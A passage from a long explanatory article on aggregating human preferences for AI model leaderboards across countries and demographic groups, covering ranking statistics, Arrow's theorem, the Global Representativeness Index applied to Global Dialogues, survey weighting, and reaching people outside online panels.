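Here η is A's advantage over B for that participant, ν measures how common ties are, and *Z* = e^η + e^(−η) + ν makes the three probabilities add up to 1. For two equally good models, ν = 0.22 gives a 10% chance of a tie and ν = 3.7 gives 65%.

The statistical model is hierarchical, which means it estimates all the groups together and pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Suppose groups' adjustments typically vary by about 0.2, and one group's adjustment would be 0.5 based on its own votes alone. The model's estimate would be about 0.47 if that figure has a standard error of 0.05, but about 0.15 if the standard error is 0.3. Finally, Prolific weights the groups to match census data and scores each AI model by its expected number of points from playing every other model once, with half a point for a tie.

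Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age made the most difference to the other models' ranks. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second in the younger group to tenth in the older one. Gemini did better with older people, so an overall ranking from a panel of mostly young volunteers could have been quite different.

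The same method could handle many countries, but because it pulls estimates towards the average, the published ranking for a country with 15 participants would mostly reflect what people elsewhere prefer. This would reduce random error but make poorly surveyed countries look more typical than they are. To avoid misleading readers, organisers could show how much of each country's estimate comes from its own votes.

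### Separate national leaderboards

Publishing a separate leaderboard for each country avoids the choice of weights. In the three-country example, X would top two tables and Y would top one. A ministry buying a chatbot for the large country would see that Y suits its people better, which the equal-weighted table does not show. But a developer that offers one model worldwide still has to decide for itself how to weigh the countries against each other.

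*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) argues for separate rankings, using about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. The top five models' ranks within a language family differed from their overall ranks by an average of 5 to 14 places, depending on the model. Grok-4, one of the five, ranked last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

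*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found sharp differences between languages on LMArena. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two voters from different language groups had a 42% to 47% chance of belonging to groups that preferred opposite models. Most of these splits were between English and languages such as Chinese, Polish and Russian.

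Some of the evidence against a global ranking is weaker than it looks. Moondra and colleagues report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because someone else voted the opposite way on the same pair. But if one model wins 64% of the decisive votes against another, the 36% against it cancel 36% in its favour, so 72% cancel in total. This can happen without any differences between groups, because the models are similar in quality and their replies vary.

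Rankings for small groups are also noisy. The researchers fitted a ranking for every group with at least 50 votes, although 52 models make 1,326 possible pairs. Among Italian creative-writing votes, some compared Llama 4 Maverick with GPT-4.1 Mini and others compared o3 with an Amazon model, but none compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. Bradley–Terry still ranked all four. Scores were far more spread out within language groups than within random groups of votes, which suggests that language matters if the random groups were equally small.

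Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a few rankings instead of one or hundreds. They count a vote as covered if at least one of the rankings gives the actual winner a high enough probability. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. However, this measure matches each vote to its best ranking after the result is known. A ranking with widely spaced scores and its exact reverse would together cover every decisive vote, whatever people's tastes. The 96% coverage therefore does not show that users fall into five natural groups. A better test would be to choose a ranking in advance from the user's language and check how well it predicts new votes.

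Khalaf and colleagues replace the ranking with a lottery that gives each model a probability of being selected. They use a "maximal lottery", a mixture that no single model can beat on average. A small change in the population can change this lottery abruptly. In their example with three models, English speakers prefer model 1 to the other two and model 2 to model 3, while Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, all by the same margin. If 51% of users speak English, the lottery always picks model 1. If 49% do, it picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each.

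The "robust lottery" is designed to prevent such jumps by maximising the win rate in the worst-served group over a range of possible group weights. On LMArena, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version divided its probability among Gemini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, which raised the lowest win rate across four language groups. This gives organisers a shortlist that doesn't depend on exact country weights. But a service that knows its user's language can do better by picking the model that speakers of that language prefer.

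### Uncertainty, ties and missing countries

The weighting rule changes how much sampling error affects a combined score. In the three-country example, suppose the gap between X and Y has a standard error of 0.02 in the large country, 0.04 in the medium one and 0.10 in the small one, where few people took part. X leads by 0.09 with equal weights (95% interval 0.02 to 0.16), while Y leads by 0.09 with population weights (95% interval 0.05 to 0.12).

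Both intervals exclude zero, but they favour different models. Each interval measures how much the result might change with another sample of people, not how much it might change with different weights. The equal-weights interval is about twice as wide as the other because 83% of its variance comes from the small country. Organisers who count countries equally therefore need good samples in small countries, where they are often hardest to get.

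The top models on a leaderboard can have very similar scores. In May 2026, 50 points separated first and fiftieth place on Arena, where a 400-point lead gives a model ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. The top model would therefore win about 57% of votes against the fiftieth. (Moondra and colleagues give 53%, which doesn't fit the scale they define.) Neighbouring models were about one point apart on average. Because it would take over 450,000 votes comparing two models directly to establish a one-point lead, many of the exact positions mean very little.

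LMArena displays models as tied when their intervals overlap, which is a cautious rule. Two scores 15 points apart, each with a margin of 10 points, would count as tied, even though the margin for the difference between them is only about 14 points if the errors are independent. HUMAINE publishes each model's probability of being the best, which is a more direct answer for buyers who want to know which model is best. Many intervals overlap below HUMAINE's top two models, and Petrova and colleagues describe many of the lower-ranked models as statistically indistinguishable.

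When participants declare a tie, the two models may be equally good, or the conversation may not have tested the quality in question. On HUMAINE, 10% of overall judgements were ties, compared with 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Participants chose their own topics, few of which would have given the models much chance to behave unsafely. A safety ranking would need requests designed to bring out the differences. Ties were also more common among people aged 55 and over (12.5%) than among those aged 18 to 34 (9.7%), so leaving ties out would give older people slightly less influence.

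If a model lacks a score for a country, averaging its remaining scores can inflate its result. In the three-country example, X's equal-weighted average rises from 0.75 to 0.83 if it isn't tested in the large country, where it scores lowest. Ranking models only on countries where all of them have scores avoids this but discards data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points to a third approach, which handles missing scores with the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank.

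Organisers can also calculate the best and worst cases. If X's score in the large country could be anything from 0 to 1, its equal-weighted average lies between 0.55 and 0.88, and its population-weighted average between 0.05 and 0.99. If the small country is missing instead, the population-weighted average can vary by only 0.004, so a population-weighted table will look almost complete without it. A country that no organiser has surveyed has a weight of zero under all four rules, including the one meant to protect the worst-served.

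### What no rule can achieve

Suppose three countries rank models X, Y and Z from best to worst. The first ranks them X, Y, Z; the second Y, Z, X; and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three countries prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so no ranking can agree with all three majorities.

Such cycles occur in real test results. Gordienko and colleagues treated accuracy, speed and answer length as three voters ranking models on a well-known set of exam questions. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two votes to one. When they searched across the available measures of accuracy and efficiency, they found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects.

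Averaging the ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. On world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the table, GPT-3.5 moved to fourth and Claude fell to fifth. Bradley–Terry rankings have a similar weakness. Khalaf and colleagues note that adding near-copies of a model can change the order of the others. A developer could exploit this by entering several versions of the same model.

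In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can avoid all such problems. Applied to countries ranking three or more models, his theorem says that no method can turn every possible combination of national rankings into one consistent ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If every country prefers X to Y, the combined ranking puts X above Y.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how countries rank those two, and not on where they put Z.
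- No single country always decides the result.

*Metritocracy* (2025) notes that Zhang and Hardt proved a version of this result for benchmarks in 2024. They found a trade-off between how diverse a benchmark's tasks are and how stable its ranking is. A leaderboard that covers countries with very different values may face the same trade-off.

The theorem applies to methods that use only the order of the models. Averaging scores, as in the three-country example, can meet all three conditions because it also uses the size of the gaps. Averaging works only if a gap of 0.10 means the same thing everywhere, which is doubtful when each country has its own rubric and judge. In the pilot of Samiksha, the Indian benchmark, LLM judges used a much narrower range of scores than people did. If the large country's judge had shrunk a true gap of 0.40 between Y and X to the recorded 0.10, Y would be ahead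 on the true scores even with equal country weights.

Another solution is to look for patterns in the rankings. Suppose a test covers emotional bonds with chatbots, and everyone agrees on how to order the models along a line from most discouraging to most welcoming of such bonds. If each country prefers models closer to its own favourite point on that line, majority votes can't form a cycle (with an odd number of countries and no ties), and the median country's favourite wins. Gordienko and colleagues call such rankings single-peaked. In their exam data, the condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried.

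Organisers could run the same check on national rankings before combining them. The check is more likely to succeed for a single issue than for a test that mixes chatbot companions with privacy, religion and politics, because a country may be permissive on one issue and strict on another. Even if it succeeds, the median country depends on whether organisers count countries or people. In the three-country example, the large country has 94% of the people, so its favourite would win every vote that counted people equally.

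## Measuring how well a sample represents the world

However organisers weight countries, the combined score depends on who answered in each one. If the Indian participants are mostly city graduates, a rule that gives India 18% of the weight gives most of that weight to city graduates. *The Global Representativeness Index* proposes a way to measure such mismatches between a sample and the population, and applies it to Global Dialogues and several large international surveys.

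### The index

The index, or GRI, compares each group's share of the sample with its share of the population:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ is the sample share of group *i* and *q*ᵢ is its population share. The sum is the total variation distance that SimBench uses to score predictions. A GRI of 0.70 means that 30% of the sample would have to move to other groups to match the population. Political scientists call the same formula the Rose Index and use it to compare the make-up of political bodies with that of the public, according to *DescriptiveRepresentation is an R package*.

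Suppose 60% of a country's people live in towns, 30% in villages and 10% in the capital. Sample A has 30% from towns, 30% from villages and 40% from the capital, so the gaps are 30, 0 and 30 points. Sample B has 90% from towns, 5% from villages and 5% from the capital, so the gaps are 30, 25 and 5 points. Both sets of gaps add up to 60 points, so both samples score 0.70.

### What weighting costs

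Organisers can correct either sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others. Each respondent's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

| Group | Share of population | Share of sample A | Weight in A | Share of sample B | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 60% | 30% | 2 | 90% | 0.67 |
| Villages | 30% | 30% | 1 | 5% | 6 |
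| Capital | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 5% | 2 |

Suppose 20% of people in villages, 50% in towns and 80% in the capital find emotional bonds with chatbots acceptable, which works out to 44% of the country. Without weights, sample A would give about 53% and sample B about 50%. With weights, each would give 44% on average.

The corrected results are less precise, though. Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, define the design effect as the variance of a result under the actual survey design, divided by its variance under simple random sampling. The effective sample size is the number of respondents divided by the design effect. When unequal weights are the only complication, the design effect is:

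*d* = Σ *q*ᵢ² / *p*ᵢ

For sample A, the sum is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.025 = 1.525, so 1,000 respondents are equivalent to about 656. For sample B, it is 0.4 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.4, so 1,000 respondents are equivalent to about 417.

Most of sample B's loss comes from the villages. It has 50 villagers where a proportional sample would have 300, so each one counts six times. If those 50 happen to be unusually fond of chatbots, weighting magnifies that chance difference. Villagers are 30% of the population but account for three-quarters of the design effect. Having too many people from a group does much less harm. Sample A has 400 people from the capital where 100 would be enough, which wastes places but doesn't add noise.

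The paper overstates how quickly underrepresenting a group raises the design effect. It says that doubling the ratio of a group's population share to its sample share quadruples the group's contribution to the design effect. But the population share is fixed, so the contribution only doubles. Halving villagers' share of the sample, for example, would raise their contribution from 1.8 to 3.6.

The effective sample size is also only a rule of thumb. The statistician Leslie Kish derived the formula for weights that vary for reasons unrelated to precision. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* warns that the formula can misstate how much precision weighting loses when weights and answers are related, and that it ignores which question the survey asked. If everyone within each group gave the same answer, 50 villagers would reveal the villages' view exactly,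 and the weighted result would have no sampling error. Real groups are never unanimous, but weighting loses less precision on questions where groups differ sharply from each other than on questions where people within each group disagree.

### Groups with no respondents

Now suppose the organisers reach no villagers and divide the 1,000 places between towns and the capital in proportion to their populations, 857 to 143. This sample, C, also scores 0.70. Weighting can't fix it, because there are no villagers' answers to count more heavily. If half the people in towns and the capital accept emotional bonds with chatbots, the national figure could be from 35% to 65%, depending on how many villagers do.

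The effective sample size does not show that sample C left out villagers. The paper calculates it only over groups that have respondents, and sample C exactly matches the population's split between towns and the capital. It therefore gets a design effect of 1 and an effective sample size of 1,000, more than twice that of sample B, which included 50 villagers. So an organiser could raise the figure by leaving villagers out. To prevent this, organisers should also publish the share of the population that belongs to groups with no respondents.

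The paper's own measure of coverage, the Diversity Score, is the percentage of population groups with at least one respondent. It includes only groups that make up more than 1/*N* of the population, where *N* is the number of respondents. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Methodology* sets the threshold half as high. In a survey of 1,000 people, Uruguay's population falls below both thresholds, so leaving the country out would not lower the score. Missing a group above the threshold lowers the score by the same amount whether the group has 10 million members or 100 million.

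### How Global Dialogues scores

The paper compares seven waves of Global Dialogues with population data from the United Nations and the Pew Research Center. It calculates the index for 13 breakdowns, from gender alone to every combination of country, gender and age bracket. The table gives the averages for eight of them.

| Breakdown | Average GRI |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
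| Religion | 0.81 |
| Region | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.60 |
| Country and religion | 0.50 |
| Country and urban or rural residence | 0.42 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 |

The score for regions is surprisingly low. Prolific sets regional quotas in proportion to population, so the score would be close to 1 if it had filled them exactly. Instead, 24% of participants would have to be in other regions to match the population. Either some quotas went unfilled, or Prolific's regions are broader than the 22 in the index. The lower score for countries is easier to explain, since Prolific doesn't balance its hard-to-reach regions by country.

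The Collective Intelligence Project also publishes an average score of 0.63 for urban or rural residence alone. With only two categories, this means the urban share of participants is about 37 points too high. If rural people are about 45% of the world's population, they make up about 8% of participants, or roughly 85 people per wave across some 60 countries. If the finding that 38% of rural participants use AI daily comes from a single wave, it has a margin of error of about 10 points even before weighting.

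Some of the shortfall at the bottom of the table is unavoidable. There are 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age, so a wave of about 1,000 people must leave most of them empty. The paper used simulations to find the best possible score for samples of different sizes:

| Participants | Highest GRI for country, gender and age |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 |
| 250 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 |
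| 2,000 | 0.87 |

Global Dialogues therefore reaches 43% of the maximum possible score. Doubling the number of participants would raise that maximum by only 8 points, while distributing the same number of participants better could in principle more than double the actual score. On country and residence, the maximum for 1,000 people is 0.95, so sample size explains very little of the shortfall in the actual score of 0.42.

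The ceiling assumes that organisers can assign every place perfectly. The Rose Index software uses an easier benchmark, the average score of a random draw. In the example of towns, villages and the capital, a planned sample of ten people could match the population exactly, with six, three and one respectively. Ten people drawn at random would score about 0.85 on average, because chance gives some groups too many places and others too few. Compared with a random draw of 1,000 people, Global Dialogues would do somewhat better than 43%, but would still fall well short of the draw's average score.

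The descriptive labels for the scores are less useful, because the Collective Intelligence Project has published two different sets. On the paper's scale, 0.83 is "excellent" and 0.42 is "moderate", but in *Python Library*, the guide to the Project's software, they are "good" and "low".

### Why 1,075 respondents count as 189

The average wave had 1,075 respondents and a design effect of 3.04 when weighted by country, gender and age. The paper reports that weighting retains 33.5% of the sample's precision, which implies an effective sample size of about 360, but it gives the effective sample size as 189.

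The difference comes from an adjustment for coverage. The paper multiplies the number of respondents by *f*, the share of them whose group also appears in the population data:

*N*eff = *N* × *f* / *d*

The paper doesn't report *f*, but 189 × 3.04 / 1,075 is about 0.53, so the calculation seems to leave out nearly half of the respondents. The "precision retained" figure doesn't account for them. The paper says reweighting uses up about two-thirds of the data budget, but going from 1,075 to 189 is a loss of 82%.

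The formula for *f* counts respondents rather than measuring the share of the world's population that the survey reached. The United Nations data cover men and women in 237 countries and territories, so nearly every adult respondent should have a matching group. Empty groups in the population don't explain the figure either. Afrobarometer, a survey of 39 African countries, reached 99.5% of the groups large enough to count, yet its published numbers imply an *f* of about 0.61.

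A more likely cause is that some labels, such as country names or age brackets, differ between the survey files and the population data. If so, the GRI may be too low. Respondents without a matching group add nothing to the index, so a survey with an *f* of 0.53 can't score above 0.53. The Collective Intelligence Project has already revised the scores once. An earlier version of its *Global Representativeness Index* website gave the first wave 0.293 and the third 0.374 on country, gender and age, while the paper gives them 0.337 and 0.348. The scores for gender and continent are identical in both, which suggests that the Project changed how it assigned people to groups or which population data it used.

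The Project's website defines the effective sample size without *f*, and that definition would give about 354. Until the Project publishes *f* and explains the unmatched respondents, 189 is best read as the effective sample size of the respondents that the software could match.

The figure for country and residence is more reliable. The design effect there averages 11.41, and 1,075 divided by 11.41 is 94, close to the reported effective sample size of 96, so nearly all respondents seem to have a match. The loss of precision comes mainly from the shortage of rural participants, whose answers need very large weights.

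For a result near 50%, a simple random sample of 1,075 people has a margin of error of 3 points. With an effective sample size of 189, the margin is about 7 points, and with 96 it is about 10. Weighting by continent alone would leave an effective sample size of 965, by the Project's estimate, but it would do little to correct the excess of city dwellers.

A small effective sample affects estimates of rare views most. If 2% of people hold a view and the effective sample size is 96, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8% to 4.8%. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) found that when proportions are small and samples moderate, such intervals often miss the true value at a higher rate than they should, and they tested seven alternatives. Organisers who want to report a small minority's view need one of these alternatives or more respondents.

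### Sharing places between large and small groups

The index counts every person in the world equally, so it gives higher scores to samples in which each country's share of respondents is closer to its share of the world's population. The paper calls this a normative choice and lets users substitute other targets. A perfectly proportional sample of 1,000 people would include about 175 Indians, about 175 Chinese and 42 Americans. Only India and China would have the 100 respondents needed to publish a score for a single segment. A survey with a high GRI is therefore useful for estimating a global percentage, but not necessarily for comparing a model with each country.

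The paper also offers a Strategic Representativeness Index, in which each group's target is proportional to the square root of its population. This gives smaller groups more places than proportional sampling would. According to the paper, this target minimises the largest relative error in any group when the variance of answers within a group is proportional to the group's size.

That derivation is wrong. Suppose one group makes up 80% of the population and has a variance of 4, and another makes up 20% and has a variance of 1. Both groups have the same average answer. The expected squared error for each group is the group's variance divided by its number of respondents.

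| Target | Respondents | Squared error, large group | Squared error, small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to population | 800 and 200 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Proportional to the square root | 667 and 333 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The proportional sample has the smaller maximum error (0.005 against 0.006), but the square-root target minimises the sum of the two errors (0.009 against 0.010).

The assumption about variance is also doubtful, since there is no obvious reason why people in large countries should disagree among themselves more than people in small ones. If the variance is the same everywhere, giving every group the same number of respondents minimizes the largest error. The paper's derivation does not support using the square root, though it is a reasonable compromise between equal and proportional samples. The software guide uses the name Strategic Representativeness Index for a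 different measure, a weighted combination of the GRI and the Diversity Score, so readers need to check which version a survey reports.

### The large international surveys

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Representativeness Index* (GRI) website compares Global Dialogues with four established survey programmes. In the table, the first five rows of scores are GRI scores, and the last two give the percentage of precision retained after weighting.

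| | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey | Pew Global Attitudes | Afrobarometer | Latinobarómetro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population it is scored against | World | World | 35 countries | 39 African countries | 17 Latin American countries |
| Participants per round | About 1,000 | About 58,000 | 41,483 | 53,444 | About 19,200 |
| Country | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Urban or rural residence | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
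| Religion | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Age | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Precision retained: country, gender and age | 34% | 43% | 52% | 50% | 40% |
| Precision retained: country and residence | 10% | 22% | 43% | 45% | 23% |

The Project scores Global Dialogues and the World Values Survey against the whole world, but the other three surveys only against the countries they cover. It argues that this makes the scores comparable, because each one measures how well a survey represents its target population. But narrowing the target population can then raise a survey's score. A perfect survey of India would score 1.00 against India and about 0.18 against the world. Averaged over all 13 breakdowns, Afrobarometer scores 0.81 against its own countries, and the Project estimates that it would score only about 0.35 against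 the world. The table therefore shows that Afrobarometer represents its narrower target population more closely than Global Dialogues represents the world, but not which survey is the better sample.

Global Dialogues and the World Values Survey share a target. Global Dialogues scores higher on country because it draws people from about 59 countries per wave, compared with an average of about 40 for the World Values Survey, and takes more of them from populous countries. The Project credits this to "deliberate design", which it says outperforms "convenience sampling" (interviewing whoever is easiest to reach). That term describes the World Values Survey poorly, since the survey uses probability sampling, according to the Project's own paper. The Project also says that its scores on combined breakdowns are 40% to 70% higher, but in the published figures the advantage is about 30% for country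 and residence and 75% for country, gender and age.

The World Values Survey scores lower for country partly because it interviews similar numbers of people in large and small countries, so that researchers can compare national results. It averages about 1,440 respondents per country, which would give a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points if they were a simple random sample. Global Dialogues averages 18, which would give a margin of about 23 points. The World Values Survey is therefore much better for comparing a model with individual countries, despite its lower GRI.

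Pew also interviews about 1,000 people per country regardless of population, so Singapore has as many respondents as India. This makes the results less precise when researchers combine the countries into one figure, but not when they report each country separately. Pew records urban or rural residence only in the 20 countries where it interviews people face to face, so its score on residence doesn't cover the other 15.

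The World Values Survey matches the world better than Global Dialogues on age and on urban or rural residence, and it retains more precision on both combined breakdowns in the table. On country, gender and age, the paper reports an average effective sample size of 5,695 for the World Values Survey and 189 for Global Dialogues. Both figures include the unexplained coverage adjustment, but that alone can't account for such a large gap.

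### "The world's most representative signal"

In its review of 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project calls Global Dialogues "the world's most representative signal of what people actually want from AI systems". The scores partly support this claim, since the mix of countries and religions in Global Dialogues is closer to the world population's than the mix in the World Values Survey, with far fewer participants. But Global Dialogues includes far fewer rural people than a representative sample would, and its results carry much less statistical weight.

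The comparison also leaves out the Gallup World Poll, probably the most obvious other candidate for the most representative survey. The nutrition organisation GAIN, which works with Gallup on a study of diets, describes the poll as the only survey to cover more than 98% of the world's adults through annual national samples. Gallup interviews people by telephone or face to face, so respondents don't need internet access.

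The Project's claim is specifically about what people want from AI, but none of the surveys in its comparison specialises in AI. Global Dialogues may be the most representative regular survey on that subject, but showing this would require scores for other international surveys about AI. The evidence better supports describing it as a frequent survey of internet users in about 60 countries, with good gender balance and very few rural participants. The Project's scores also don't show steady improvement. The eighth wave, with 904 participants, scored 0.296 on country, gender and age, lower than any of the first seven.

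### What the index leaves out

The index's accuracy depends on its population data. The figures on religion date from 2010 and those on urban and rural residence from 2018. In countries where many people have left organised religion since 2010, a sample that matches today's population would score lower for having too few believers. The paper acknowledges this and recommends updating the data every five years.

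The index also counts every mismatch equally. If a survey has too few Bangladeshis, the score for country falls by the same amount whether Indians or Canadians take their places, although one substitution may change the results far more than the other. The scores for region and continent partly reflect this difference, but the index has no general way to account for how similar groups are.

Both authors have connections to the project they are measuring. Hadfield and Konya (2025), in *About*, give their affiliations as the Collective Intelligence Project and Remesh, and the Collective Intelligence Project built Global Dialogues in partnership with Remesh and Prolific. The scores are not flattering, since 0.34 is "poor" on the paper's own scale, and outsiders can recalculate everything because the code, population data and survey data are public. The authors' interests matter less in the scores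 themselves than in choices such as which surveys to compare and how to describe their sampling.

A more basic problem is that the index doesn't measure how participants differ from the rest of their group. According to the paper, such differences can bias the results even when a sample has a high GRI. Suppose 60% of Indian women aged 25 to 34 are online, and 60% of those online trust chatbots, compared with 30% of those offline. The true figure for the group is 48%, but an online panel would give about 60%, whatever its size. Weighting by country, gender and age wouldn't change this 12-point error, because every respondent in the group has the same weight.

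An error of that size is typical of a random sample of 17 people. The effective sample size would not reveal this error, because it measures only the random error from a small sample or unequal weights. None of the index's 13 breakdowns includes internet access, education or language, so a survey could get the top score on all of them without including anyone who is offline.

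## Reaching people outside online panels, in their own languages

About 2 billion people, or 24% of the world's population, do not use the internet, according to figures that ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, published in November. Weighting an online sample can't add these people to it. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Internet use is also higher in urban areas (82%) than in rural ones (63%), among men (79%) than among women (74%), and among people aged 15 to 24 (86%) than among everyone else (74%).

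### People who are online but not on a panel

Lack of internet access explains only a small part of the rural shortfall in Global Dialogues, which is about 37 points. If 45% of the world's population is rural, ITU's rates imply that rural people are about 39% of internet users, so a random sample of everyone online would be about 6 points short. Most of the shortfall of about 37 points comes from rural people who have internet access but have not joined the panel.

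Many people outside online panels can't join them. Prolific, which recruits for Global Dialogues, lists 36 countries whose residents can sign up, none of them in Africa. People elsewhere can join a waiting list. For researchers, Prolific also lists "small participant populations" in 16 other countries, including India, Indonesia, Egypt, Kenya and Malaysia. Nigeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe are on neither list. Prolific explains in its *Participant FAQs* that it can't verify identity documents with confidence in some countries.

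Banks reports that Prolific opened its panel to people in new countries for Global Dialogues, which helps explain how a wave can cover about 60 countries. But a sample proportional to population would need about 175 Indians per wave, and Prolific has few members in India. Prolific also accepts people from unsupported countries if they live in supported ones, so Nigerians can normally join from Toronto but not from Lagos. A study that selects people by nationality may therefore end up with emigrants.

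Surveys also exclude people who don't speak the languages they are offered in. Global Dialogues offers seven languages, and many projects offer only English. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of AI practitioners and the public, was in English and open to people in any country, but most of its respondents were European millennials. The researchers say that logistics and ethics approval kept them from reaching rural communities with limited technology, and that they also missed elderly people.

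### PLURAL: survey answers without local judges

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from Cornell University, shows how these gaps affect AI research. The researchers wanted to train models on the values of people in many countries, so they started with the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. Trained interviewers collected the answers face to face, so people without internet access could take part.

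The researchers turned these answers into training data in four steps:

1. They sorted the survey into 59 groups of related questions and kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about facts and habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services.
2. They chose 20 countries and drew 100 respondents from each, matching the country's mix of sex, age and education.
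3. For each respondent and question group, a language model wrote five requests for advice. Each came with a reply that fitted the respondent's survey answers and another that went against them.
4. A language model expanded the replies into the style of a chatbot.

This procedure would produce at most 410,000 examples (20 × 100 × 41 × 5), although the paper gives the total as roughly 500,000. All the examples are in English.

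In one example, a mother in a village in Matabeleland North, Zimbabwe, asks what to do if her country calls on her to fight in a war. Her husband works far away in Harare, and she supports the family. A language model invented this dilemma, guided by a real Zimbabwean's survey answers. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 examples by hand and found that 98% were faithful to the survey answers. That check can't establish whether the respondent would have preferred the reply, because someone who tells an interviewer they would fight for their country might still advise this mother to stay at home.

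The team then trained a small Llama model separately for five countries, rewarding it for preferring the replies that fitted the survey. This moved its answers closer to each country's scores in GLOBE, a study of culture in 62 societies, and reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). However, the GLOBE scores come from middle managers, whose values may differ from those of villagers. The five trained models also varied only 18% as much as the real country profiles.

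The team next sought evaluators in the five countries to check what a language model had made of the survey answers. They recruited 68 people in India, 75 in Brazil and 33 in Japan, at $8 an hour. Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to run the study there, although the original survey had interviewed national samples in both countries, typically of at least 1,200 people.

The same is true of PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences about chatbot replies that predates PLURAL. It has participants from 75 countries, but Agarwal and colleagues count only nine from India, nine from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe. The number of countries is therefore a poor guide to how many people took part from each.

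### Why matching age and gender is not enough

Of the 143 evaluators in India and Brazil, 110 were men and none was 60 or older. To reduce the effect of this imbalance, Agarwal and colleagues asked which reply was more typical of values in the country, not which one the evaluator preferred. Evaluators chose the trained model's reply over the original model's 66% of the time, though the result for Brazil alone (58%) was not statistically significant. But to judge what is typical, a 25-year-old man in Bengaluru has to guess what a 60-year-old woman in a village thinks, and his guess may be a stereotype.

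Quotas would have fixed the imbalance in age and gender, but other differences can remain. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey about AI in eight countries, had strict quotas for both, but its researchers still warned that online panels in developing countries tend to be more urban than the population. Joining a panel also takes literacy, a device, some spare time and a way to receive payment. A 60-year-old woman who meets these conditions may fill the quota for older women but have more in common with a young office worker than with her neighbours.

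An unusual sample can still give typical answers. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 30% of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI, but their views did not differ significantly from the other respondents' views. However, everyone in that comparison was online and fluent in English, so it can't show how either group differs from people who are neither. To find out, organisers need to ask at least some people outside the panel the same questions.

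### How many people dropped out in India

People can drop out even after organisers recruit a good sample. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national deliberative poll that surveyed 1,068 people at baseline. There were 570 people in the treatment and control groups, and 271 completed the final survey after deliberation.

If all 570 people were supposed to complete the final survey, 299 of them (52%) dropped out. But the 271 counted "after deliberation" may be the whole treatment group, since the control group didn't deliberate. The other 299 would then be the control group, and none of the 570 would have dropped out.

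The second reading seems more likely. The event appears to be the Indian part of the five-country forum of October 2024. According to totals from Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 46% of the people in that forum's two groups deliberated and 54% were controls. The split of 271 to 299 is close to that, at 48% to 52%. The table of participants by country would show whether this reading is right.

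On this reading, the losses came earlier, between the baseline survey and the two final groups, when the count fell by 498 people, or 47%. Some may have declined or failed to turn up, and the organisers may never have invited others. Nobody can calculate a dropout rate without knowing how many people the organisers invited to each group.

Such losses can make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose 60% of the original 1,068 people supported a proposal in the baseline survey, including 70% of the 271 who later deliberated. Even if none of the 271 changed their minds, comparing the full baseline survey with the final one would show a 10-point rise. Comparing the 271 with their own earlier answers avoids this error, though it doesn't make them typical of India.

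### Ways to reach more people

Organisers have several alternatives to a panel, and each one adds different people.

| Method | People it adds | Main weakness | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media adverts | Internet users who aren't on a panel | People decide for themselves whether to click | Questionnaires, or recruiting for an online deliberation |
| Phone interviews | Phone owners who are offline or can't read | Interviews must be short, and many poor people have no phone | Questionnaires |
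| Face-to-face interviews | Almost anyone interviewers can safely visit | Slow and expensive | Questionnaires, or recruiting for a local meeting |
| Automated voice interviews | People who would rather speak than type | Software may misunderstand less common languages and accents | Questionnaires with open questions |
| Paid local workers | Speakers of languages that panels lack | A small group with digital skills | Writing and judging test questions |

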